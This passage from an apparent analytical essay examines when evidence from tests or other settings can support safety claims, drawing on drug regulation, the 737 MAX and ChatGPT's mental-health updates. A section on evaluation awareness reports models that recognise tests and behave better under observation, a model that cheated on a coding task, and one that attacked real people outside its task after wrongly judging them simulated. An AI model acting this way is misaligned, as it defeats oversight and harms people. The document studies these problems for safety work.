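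The FDA has accepted high worst-case error rates before. Kopp-Schneider and her co-authors cite epilepsy trials in which the agency allowed comparisons with historical controls, even though the false-positive rate of such comparisons can in principle reach 100%.

Companies and industry groups broadly welcomed the draft but wanted clearer rules, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*. BIO, a biotechnology trade group, asked the FDA to say when it expects trials to meet the conventional error limit and when that is optional, and to give separate advice for small populations. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, worried that the documentation requirements would discourage even the use of priors that contain no outside information. The American Academy of Pediatrics wanted the FDA to stop treating children as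 one group, because adult data may be relevant to a teenager but not to a small child.

The statistician Frank Harrell objects to holding Bayesian decisions to conventional error limits. He thinks this causes confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that a drug works given the data. Ji (2026) cites this view in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, a commentary on the draft, and thinks the effects of such limits on Bayesian rules need more study.

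The guidance was apparently still a draft in July 2026 or later, because Friede and Röver call it a draft in their reply to the July version of Calderazzo and colleagues' paper.

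## When borrowing becomes unsafe extrapolation

Borrowing adds evidence from elsewhere to target evidence that could still overturn the conclusion. It becomes extrapolation when no available target evidence could do so. Both may use the same prior and software, so to tell them apart, the developer can list the possible target results before testing and check whether any would lead them to reject the conclusion.

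### Fifty target cases, five and none

Suppose the chatbot's developer again gives each of the 1,000 source cases a tenth of the weight of a target case and uses a safety limit of 5%. The table shows how many target failures would lead to rejection, and how often an unsafe system would produce that many.

| Target cases | Failures needed to reject | Rejected if it really fails 10% | Rejected if it really fails 20% |
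| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 67% |
| 0 | Cannot be rejected | 0% | 0% |

With 50 cases the developer is borrowing, because a dangerous system would very probably fail at least one. The developer is extrapolating if there are no cases, since the change passes untested. Five cases fall in between. One failure would overturn the conclusion, but a system that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five, so the tests offer little protection.

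If each source case gets full weight, the 1,000 source cases outweigh even 50 target cases, so the analysis is still close to extrapolation despite including a lot of direct evidence.

Whether borrowing is safe also depends on the claim. Data from eight patients can show whether a drug reaches the right tissue in people like them, but will probably not reveal a fatal side effect that occurs in one patient in 70.

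Extrapolation is sometimes reasonable, and it is the only option for situations without precedent. The FDA's draft framework for gene-editing treatments would allow it when a developer changes only the part of the treatment that finds the mutation. But confidence in an extrapolation comes entirely from the argument that source and target are alike, and that argument can't come from a statistical model.

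### The extrapolator's circle

Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks described a basic problem with such arguments in *Brute Science* (1996), a book about animal experiments. Scientists study rats because they can't do the same experiments on people. To know that a result applies to people, they have to know that rats and people are alike in the ways that matter. But if they knew enough about people to establish this, it seems they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

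Steel proposes comparing mechanisms. Researchers work out how a cause produces its effect in the source, then compare source and target only at the stages where they are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but has almost no effect in mice. Researchers can't ethically test it on people, but they can compare how the livers of all three species process the toxin and how much of it binds to DNA. People resemble rats more than mice in these respects, so the result in rats is the better guide. Researchers also don't have to check every stage, because an early difference that affects the outcome should show up at a later stage.

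This breaks the circle, since partial knowledge of the target can be enough. But the shortcut works only if every route from cause to effect passes through the stage researchers compare. Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson objected in 2013 that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, and that a mechanism may behave differently outside the conditions researchers studied it in. Similar mechanisms also don't imply similar rates. A chatbot could fail through the same process 1% of the time in one situation and 5% in another.

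Comparing mechanisms is therefore better at showing that a harm is possible than at showing that it is absent. One shared route is enough to make aflatoxin a likely danger to people. To show that something is safe, researchers must rule out every route, including any that exists only in the target.

### Formal conditions

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a causal result from one population can be carried over to another, which they call transportability. In the simplest case, the formula is

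P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z

P refers to the source and P\* to the target. do(x) means that someone sets x, for example by installing a new version of a model. The outcome is y, and z is a feature more common in one population than in the other. Researchers take the source result for each value of z and weight it by how common that value is in the target.

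Suppose the chatbot fails in 0.5% of short conversations and 5% of long ones. If 10% of source conversations are long, the overall failure rate there is 0.95%. If 80% of target conversations are long, the formula gives 4.1%. This is correct only if conversation length accounts for every difference between source and target that affects failures. Fauvel and colleagues make a similar point about adjusting adult results for age. Age stands in for differences in development, metabolism and disease that researchers may not have fully measured, so the adjustment still needs an assumption about the remaining differences.

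The formula also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source:

if P\*(z) > 0, then P(z) > 0

If 10% of target conversations are of a kind that never occurs in the source, the source data can't be used to estimate their failure rate. That rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so these conversations could add up to ten percentage points to the overall failure rate. To show that the overall rate is within a 5% safety limit, the developer has to test these conversations directly or make an assumption about how often they fail.

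Machine-learning theorists have studied the same problem for classifiers that learn in one setting and work in another. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that

target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ

Here d measures how well the available classifiers can distinguish inputs from the two settings. The last term, λ, is the lowest error, summed over both settings, that a single classifier of the chosen type could have. Developers need only inputs from the target to estimate d, but they also need the correct answers to estimate λ. If the source error is 1% and d/2 is two percentage points, the bound is 4% when λ is 1% and 13% when λ is 10%.

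A companion paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed that without labelled target data, no algorithm can guarantee success unless both d and λ are small. This is true even if each input has the same correct answer in both settings. For example, two possible worlds could have identical source data and identical target inputs, but opposite correct answers for the target inputs that never occur in the source. An algorithm would receive the same data in both worlds and so return the same classifier, which would be wrong on at least half of those inputs in at least one world. More source data would not help, because it would also be identical in both worlds.

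### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin and typically stop walking at 12 or 13. A modified virus delivers a gene for a shortened version of the protein, micro-dystrophin. The FDA approved it in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, the agency extended approval on June 20, 2024 to all patients aged four or over, including those who could no longer walk.

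Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, explained the decision in *Center Director Decisional Memo*. He argued that the treatment works by a similar mechanism in both groups, so raising micro-dystrophin was "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" in patients who could not walk. Eight such patients had received the treatment, and their micro-dystrophin levels ranged from barely detectable to more than 100% of normal dystrophin. The six who took a test of arm function lost 3.8 points on average, compared with 6.3 in the records of 54 untreated patients.

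This resembles Steel's method. Marks had direct evidence about an intermediate stage in the target, and borrowed the link between that stage and the benefit from boys who could walk. That link was uncertain. The main trial, in 125 boys aged four to seven, missed its primary goal on a scale of motor function (p = 0.24), though treated boys did better on some timed tests. Micro-dystrophin correlated moderately with results on two of these tests, based on data from 17 boys.

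Singer and Wang (2024) recommended rejection in *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum*. BioPharma Dive reported that three FDA review teams and two senior officials did the same, but Marks overruled them.

The dispute was about whether the treatment worked, and there was little disagreement about its safety. Singer and Wang considered the safety data acceptable for such a serious disease. Marks agreed with the reviewers' conclusions on safety but noted that data on patients who could not walk were limited. None of the 156 treated patients had died, but only eight of them were unable to walk, and zero deaths among eight patients is compatible with a death rate of up to 31%.

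There were also reasons to expect a difference. In the main trial, 41% of treated boys had signs of acute liver injury, mostly mild, compared with 8% on placebo. The dose rises with body weight up to 70 kg, and the heaviest boy in that trial weighed 41.6 kg. A 70 kg teenager would receive about 1.7 times as much virus in total as that boy would. Singer and Wang found no link between dose and serious side effects, but only two patients in any trial had received more than the standard dose for 70 kg, which is too few to be likely to reveal a link.

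In March 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, announced that a patient had died of acute liver failure. The company said this was more severe than any liver injury previously reported for the drug, according to BioSpace's *Second Patient Dies After Receiving Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Elevidys*. Sarepta (2025) announced a second death on June 15. Neither patient could walk. Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta reports 2nd death after DMD gene therapy Elevidys* reports that more than 900 patients had received the drug by then, including 140 who could not walk. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Sarepta stops shipments of Elevidys for non-ambulatory DMD patients* gives the number who could not walk as 150.

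Two deaths in 140 patients is a rate of 1.4%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 5%. At 1.4%, a group of eight has an 89% chance of no deaths, and a 95% chance of at least one death would require about 208 patients. If the risk were the same for everyone, there would be only about a 2.4% chance that both deaths fell among the patients who could not walk. This suggests that those patients were at higher risk, although two deaths are too few to establish it.

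Fierce Pharma reports that the suspected cause is an immune reaction to the virus that carries the gene, though the company had not found a single risk factor. If so, micro-dystrophin did not cause the harm. The argument from a similar mechanism was about the benefit, and had no bearing on how the two groups would react to the virus.

On November 14, FDA (2025) withdrew the approval for patients who can't walk, added its most prominent type of warning, and required a safety study of 200 patients. Sarepta (2026) is now giving about 25 patients who can't walk an additional drug to suppress the immune system, and expects 12-week results from the full group in the first quarter of 2027. Even if nobody dies, the upper bound on the death rate will be 11%. If the additional drug leaves the risk at 1.4%, there is still a 70% chance that nobody will die. A favourable conclusion would therefore have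 to rely on milder liver injury, which is common enough to measure in 25 people, and assume that preventing mild injuries also prevents fatal ones.

### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, many cardiologists similarly assumed that the drugs encainide and flecainide would prevent deaths after a heart attack by suppressing extra heartbeats. Patients who had frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and a pilot study of about 500 patients had confirmed that the drugs suppressed the beats. The study was too small to measure the drugs' effect on deaths.

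The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested the assumption directly. It first gave patients the drugs and then randomised only those whose extra beats had decreased enough, so the intermediate step had worked in everyone who entered the comparison. The organisers stopped the two drugs in April 1989. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died over an average of ten months' follow-up, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

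The link between extra beats and deaths came from patients who were not taking these drugs. The usual explanation for the deaths is that the drugs also slow electrical signals in damaged heart muscle, which can trigger a fatal rhythm. Counting extra beats could not reveal this danger, because it is separate from the drugs' effect on extra beats. Doctors still prescribe flecainide to some people without such heart damage, so its safety depends heavily on who takes it.

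The expectation of benefit also influenced the trial's design. The planners originally chose a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The monitoring board added a limit for harm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending a 1967 certificate. Under this procedure, a manufacturer mainly has to show that the changes are safe, and much of the unchanged design can keep its earlier approval. One change was MCAS, software that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high.

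Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the familiar problem of a runaway stabiliser and quickly follow the procedure for it. Decades of experience with earlier 737s seemed to support this, and Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator. But the NTSB found in 2019 that these tests had moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that would trigger MCAS. In a real failure, the faulty sensor would also set off several other alerts, which the crew would have to interpret at the same time.

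Experience with the older aircraft could even mislead pilots. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. MCAS bypassed that cut-out. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The FAA had reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, with software that compares two sensors.

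Before the first crash, the approval depended on an extrapolation about how crews would respond. Afterwards there was direct evidence against that extrapolation, but the FAA still relied on pilots to follow the procedure. Evidence from the target situation protects people only if someone has decided beforehand what result will stop the system and has the authority to stop it.

### Checks before borrowing

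A tipping-point analysis shows how much drift would reverse the conclusion. The developer repeats the original analysis, shifting the source data further towards danger each time, until the change no longer passes. FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods mentions a related option, which is to add an assumed bias to the model when there is reason to suspect one. For the chatbot, the developer can multiply the source's 1% failure rate by a factor before borrowing it at a weight of 0.1.

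| Clean target cases | Factor at which the change stops passing |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.9 |

With 20 clean cases, the change passes only if the developer can assume that the target's failure rate is less than about 1.9 times the source's. The developer should compare this factor with how much failure rates are known to vary. If the spread between situations is 0.5 on the log-odds scale, there is an 18% chance, before testing, that the target's rate is at least 1.9 times the source's. Clean tests do little to rule this out, because small samples seldom reveal a difference of this size.

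Multiplying the source's failure rate doesn't work if the source had no failures, because the result is still zero. No Elevidys patient, for example, had died before the extension. Analysts should instead add a failure rate that exists only in the target, such as a 1% risk of death, and check whether the decision would still be justified and whether the target data could have revealed the risk.

Developers should also trace how a change could cause harm separately from how it could bring benefit. For Elevidys, this meant comparing immune reactions and total doses as well as micro-dystrophin. For the 737 MAX, it meant testing how crews responded to the faulty sensor and all the alerts it set off. If the target situation contains a route to harm that the source lacks, source data can't put an upper limit on the risk from that route, however heavily they are weighted. The developer has to test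 the route directly, block it or avoid the target situation.

Choosing a source because its results look good can also bias the estimate. Suppose five source situations all have a true failure rate of 2%, and a developer tests each 200 times and borrows from the one with the lowest measured failure rate. That measured rate will be about 0.9% on average. Fixing the selection rules before the search prevents this. FDA says it can also help to settle the details of the borrowing method before anyone on the team sees the source results. It lists differences that make a source less relevant, including how researchers measured the outcome, how old the data are and whether standard care has changed since. For AI systems, a change in the grading model or the tools available to the system would also make a source less relevant.

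Finally, developers should ask which way the source is likely to be wrong. Boys who could walk were lighter and received less virus, and the simulated MCAS failures came without the confusing alerts. In both cases the source was easier than the target, so it tended to understate the risk. Staged tests of a language model can also understate the risk if the model recognises them as tests.

A source that is harder than the target can support a stronger claim with a weaker assumption. If 299 cases without a failure show that a system fails less than 1% of the time in a harder situation, the same limit applies to the target. The developer only needs to know which situation is harder, not how similar the two are. But the source has to be more likely to provoke the particular harm the developer is worried about. A set of prompts that is difficult in general may contain nothing that provokes it.

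## Whether tests of a language model stand in for its use

Before release, nearly all evidence about a language model comes from tests. Even a test that stages the target situation gives only indirect evidence about how the model will behave in real use. Testers can make test cases exchangeable with real ones by drawing them at random from real use. Cases written by people or other models are seldom exchangeable in this way, because they are often harder and shorter than real conversations, they may date from an earlier version of the model, and the model may recognise them as tests.

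### Cases chosen because they are hard

Developers need only a few test cases to find problems if they use hard prompts, such as the ones OpenAI collected from earlier models' failures. Nobody expects the failure rate on these prompts to match the rate in real use, but developers may hope that relative changes carry over, so that halving the failures in the test also halves them in use.

Williams and colleagues published both measures for nine kinds of harmful content over three releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models. Both measures fell in seven cases.

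| Harmful content and new version | Fall on hard prompts | Fall in real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 | 87% | 53% |
| Help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.2 | 53% | 44% |
| Sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 23% |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 | 35% | 20% |
| Self-harm, GPT-5.2 | 35% | 9% |
| Self-harm, GPT-5.4 | 72% | 26% |
| Help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 | 100% | 14% |

The failure rate fell more on hard prompts than in real use in all seven comparisons. Some of the changes in real use are uncertain, because a rate of five per 100,000 means only about ten failures in the roughly 200,000 conversations sampled for GPT-5.2. But the consistent pattern suggests that hard prompts tend to exaggerate improvements.

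There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose failures come in several kinds. Let fₖ be the share of the old version's failures that are of kind k, and rₖ the share of those that the change removes. Then

overall fall = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + …

Suppose a change removes 95% of failures with obvious delusions and 20% of failures with subtle ones. If obvious delusions account for 92% of failures in the test but 60% in real use, the change reduces failures by 89% in the test but only 65% in real use. A test built from known failures probably contains mostly the kinds that developers already understand, which are also the easiest to train away. The new version may also have new weaknesses, which a collection of the old version's failures will include only by luck.

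### Long conversations

Many tests score a single answer, and so does replaying real conversations with a new model. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. However, those forecasts were averages over all traffic, which can hide failures in a few long conversations with people in crisis.

Small risks add up over a conversation. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of failure, a conversation with 50 answers has a 39% chance of at least one failure. The answers also influence what the user writes next. A model that agrees with a mild delusion may get a more delusional message in reply, which is harder to handle. Replaying recorded conversations can't show a spiral that the new model would have started, because the earlier answers in them came from the old model.

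OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, compared with 0.01% of messages. A safety claim that limits failures per message therefore doesn't limit how many of these people receive a harmful answer, unless the developer also knows how many messages they send and whether failures cluster in the same conversations.

### A new version of the model

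Results from an old version of a model are source data for a new one, and an update can make some failures more common and related ones less common. Williams and colleagues found that answers encouraging emotional dependence rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Answers that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2, while unsafe answers about self-harm fell from 5.1 to 3.7. A developer who pooled the three topics to judge the update could easily have missed the rise in answers encouraging emotional dependence.

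Even data from the same version of a model can go out of date. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one version than between one version and the next, though the reverse was true for the kinds that varied most. The weekly variation may be partly because OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions after release, and partly because users change what they ask.

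### When the model recognises the test

Test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways. They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of GPT-5.2's conversations and test runs, and asked it whether each was a test. They also checked how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test of its alignment, and how often it reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee it. The tests included some for scheming (covertly working against the developer's aims) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring), as well as ordinary coding and mathematics tests.

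| Share of runs | Real use | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | Ability tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector labels the run a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 27% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% | 76% | 0.8–29% |

The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real use seem to have come mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The first row shows what a model can work out when asked, and it may notice less than that while answering. None of the tests involved users in crisis, so these figures don't show how often a model would recognise a test that did.

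The results are still strong evidence for replay, since replayed conversations were much closer to real use than the alignment tests were on all three measures. Newer models may be more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

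Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is less evidence on this. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

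Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A developer would need this estimate to correct a measured failure rate.

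In the worst case, a model never fails when it recognises a test and fails at its real rate otherwise. If it passes 300 tests but recognises 99% of them, only about three are informative, and the 95% upper bound on its real failure rate is 63% instead of 1%. If it recognises 5%, about the share the detector picked out among replayed conversations, 285 tests are informative and the bound stays close to 1%.

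Developers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same cases with and without an added sign that they are tests. A difference in behaviour shows that it does, but finding no difference is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the added sign has no effect on a model that had already recognised the test.

Models can also mistake real people for part of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

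### Hierarchical models of AI tests

Evaluators already use hierarchical models to combine AI tests. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for this purpose. Questions are grouped into benchmarks, and benchmarks into domains such as coding or reasoning, with each model having results in several domains. The package estimates all the success rates together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially when a test has fewer than 20 data points.

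The hierarchical model improves on treating every run as independent. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, models usually passed all of their attempts at a task or none, so the 11,650 runs contained far less information than the same number of independent runs would have. A version of the hierarchical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better. A later study using the same package, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that ignoring the grouping biased the estimates and could produce spurious differences between models.

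The priors must be chosen carefully when there are few cases. In an example, Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between domains, on the log-odds scale, a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. Its median is 0.067, so under this prior coding and reasoning should be almost equally difficult, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. With 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, the data easily outweighed the prior. If there were only 20 questions from a domain where the language model succeeds about half the time, and the spread were at its prior median, about 98% of the estimate would come from the shared mean. In the earlier chatbot example, the same spread would give each source case 92% of the weight of a target case. A developer who copied this prior into a safety test would pool the data almost completely, perhaps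 without realising it.

Another rule in the package's guide is unsafe for small tests. Two models count as equivalent under this rule if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies within the wider one. Suppose the old version failed 50 of 1,000 cases, which gives an interval of about 4% to 6.5%, and the new version failed none of 20. With a flat prior, the new version's interval runs from 0 to 13% and contains the other, so the two would count as equivalent even though the new version's failure rate could be more than twice the old one's.

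A related approach, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In its usual form, the chance that a model answers a question safely is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general level of safety, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied this approach to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The approach could predict a model's performance from 1% to 3% of the questions, and could help detect when a provider had changed a model without announcing it.

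Luettgau and colleagues go further and write that their estimates support more confident generalisation to new contexts, including real-world deployment. Their data can't establish this, because every group in the model is a test. Suppose the log-odds of failure in test j are

yⱼ = μ + uⱼ + d + error

where μ is the average in real use, uⱼ is how much test j differs from other tests, and d is a shift that all tests share, for example because the model recognises them. The results reveal the spread of uⱼ and the sum μ + d. Adding more benchmarks measures that sum more precisely, but never separates μ from d. If recognition lowers the failure rate in every test, a hierarchical model will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. Estimating d requires measurements of the same situations in both tests and real use, and few developers have published any.

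### ChatGPT and users in crisis

OpenAI published such a comparison for a change to ChatGPT in October 2025. On October 3 it updated the default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to users in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses and giving advice. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour and used them both to train the model and to measure the results.

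The tests contained more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each of three topics. The table compares the updated model with the August 15 version. The two columns that show reductions refer to answers that did not fully meet OpenAI's guides.

| Topic | Share of messages | Desired answers on hard cases | Fall in undesired answers, hard cases | Estimated fall, real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
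| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 0.01% | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.03% | 50% → 97% | 94% | 80% |

The 0.01% figure for the first topic covers only psychosis and mania, while the tests for that topic also included isolated delusions. For the same topic, the 65% figure refers to challenging conversations in real traffic.

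All three topics improved in both the tests and real traffic, so the test results matched the direction of the change. They were less reliable about its size, which is clearer from the share of old failures that remained than from the size of the falls. For psychosis and mania, 11% remained in the tests and 35% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the figures were 6% and 20%, so for both topics the share remaining in real traffic was about three times that in the tests. For self-harm, the test slightly understated the improvement, with 39% remaining compared with 35% in real traffic.

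Three topics are too few to calculate a correction. If the topics are exchangeable and their ratios of real to tested remainders follow a log-normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth topic's ratio runs from about 0.05 to 85. A developer who measured a tenfold improvement in a test on a fourth topic could therefore conclude almost nothing from these data about the size of the improvement in use.

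OpenAI's choice of test cases may explain part of the pattern. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the tests for mental health and emotional reliance as new and built around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. These are the two topics where the tests exaggerated the improvement. The addendum also includes two older tests for self-harm. Undesired answers fell by 47% and 44% on these, compared with 61% on the other self-harm test, so the estimated improvement depended on the choice of test even within one topic.

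The fall in the self-harm figure for real traffic also doesn't measure the new model's effect alone, because OpenAI attributes it to the model together with additional safeguards. Its other changes included wider access to crisis hotlines and sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. To isolate the model's effect, OpenAI would have had to give some users the new version and others the old one at the same time, which might be hard to justify if it believed the new one was safer.

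#### What the classifier counts

Measuring real traffic requires finding the one message in 10,000 that is relevant. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept false alarms to find a useful share of the relevant conversations. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of relevant messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. In ten million messages, it finds 900 of the 1,000 relevant ones but also flags about 10,000 others, so only about 8% of flagged messages are relevant.

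False alarms can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose undesired answers fell by 89%, from 400 to 44, but the classifier wrongly counted another 150 both before and after the update. The count would fall from 550 to 194, or 65%. False alarms alone could produce the gap between the test and real traffic for psychosis and mania, even if the change worked equally well in both. Missed messages could have the opposite effect. If the classifier and the model both overlook subtle signs of mania, the true improvement is smaller than 65%. OpenAI published neither its classifier's precision nor the share of relevant conversations it finds, so outsiders can't tell which error was larger.

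#### What the clinicians found

Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. This is useful evidence that the improvement was not just an artefact of automated grading. But it can't confirm the size of the other figures, because those compare against the August version of GPT-5, which is a newer model than GPT-4o.

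The raters agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If each answer has a correct rating and the raters make mistakes independently, agreement of about 74% means that each rater is wrong about 15% of the time. If undesired answers truly fell from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%, the measured rate would fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of only 49%. The clinicians' ratings may therefore understate the improvement.

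If each rater wrongly fails 15% of good answers, one rater's verdicts can't show that a model meets a strict safety limit, because even a perfect model would appear to fail that often. Taking the majority verdict of five independent raters would lower this to about 3%. More raters wouldn't help where clinicians disagree about what a good answer is, because they then don't agree on what counts as a failure. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AISI, describes a statistical framework for checking automated graders, but there must also be a reliable standard to check them against.

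#### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI did not publish absolute failure rates in real traffic for the model it changed. If the August version failed in 40% of relevant messages, a 65% fall would leave a rate of 14%, but if it failed in 1%, the new rate would be 0.35%. Only the second would be within a safety limit of 1%. OpenAI also did not give confidence intervals for its real-traffic estimates or the number of conversations they were based on.

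Williams and colleagues later published absolute rates on the same topics, but for ChatGPT's reasoning models and as a share of all answers. Dividing these rates by OpenAI's earlier estimates doesn't give a valid failure rate. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence in 32.1 of every 100,000 answers, while OpenAI had estimated that 30 of every 100,000 messages show heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Assuming one answer per message, the failure rate would be 107%. The two figures must cover different messages, which is unsurprising because their models, dates and definitions differ.

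The hard cases might still give an upper limit on the updated model's failure rate in real conversations. The model gave an undesired answer in about 8% of more than 1,000 cases on psychosis, mania and similar symptoms. If those cases are independent and harder for it than real conversations, its failure rate in real conversations is below 10% with 95% confidence. OpenAI chose the cases because they were likely to elicit undesired answers, so they were almost certainly harder than average for the older models. It is less clear whether they were still harder for a model trained to follow the same guides. The limit would also cover only failures that the guides define and the automated grader can detect.

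The change had at least one apparent drawback. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, the updated model gave false answers 52% of the time, compared with 49% for the August version. The change may still be worthwhile, but a test limited to sensitive conversations would not have revealed this increase.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI has since concentrated on long conversations. In October 2025 it had already estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health and a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who can be notified if the user may need support. By then more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 0.07% of them showed signs of psychosis or mania,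 as in the October estimate, that would be about 630,000 people a week.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described a change to how ChatGPT handles risks that become clear only over time. A request that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous after earlier signs that the user intends self-harm or violence. OpenAI trained the model to connect such signs within a conversation. It also added "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another for a limited time.

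| Internal test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These are improvements in "safe-response performance", and OpenAI did not give the starting point needed to interpret them. If 50% is a relative gain, safe answers could have risen from 20% to 30%, which would remove an eighth of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which would remove three quarters. The October figures were falls in undesired answers, so readers can't compare the two updates.

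OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary can affect several later conversations, so failures in those conversations would not be independent.

The May update addresses a weakness of single-answer tests, which can't include a warning sign from an earlier conversation. But its evidence comes entirely from conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and OpenAI published no estimate of the update's effect in real traffic. GPT-5.5 Instant was by then ChatGPT's default model, so the real-traffic figures from October 2025 were for a version that most users no longer had.

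## What a safety certificate can and cannot state

A safety certificate would have to state a limit on failures, a confidence level and the assumptions behind them. None of OpenAI's published figures qualifies. For rare and dangerous situations, arguably nobody can issue such a certificate before release without relying on an untested assumption.

### The argument against certification

The argument has four premises:

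1. A certificate has to show that the failure rate in the target situation is below some limit b.
2. Showing this directly takes about 3/b independent target cases without a failure.
3. Developers can't get that many target cases before release.
4. Evidence from source situations can fill the gap only with an assumption about drift, and the few available target cases can't check that assumption.

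The conclusion follows if all four are true, but there are good objections to each.

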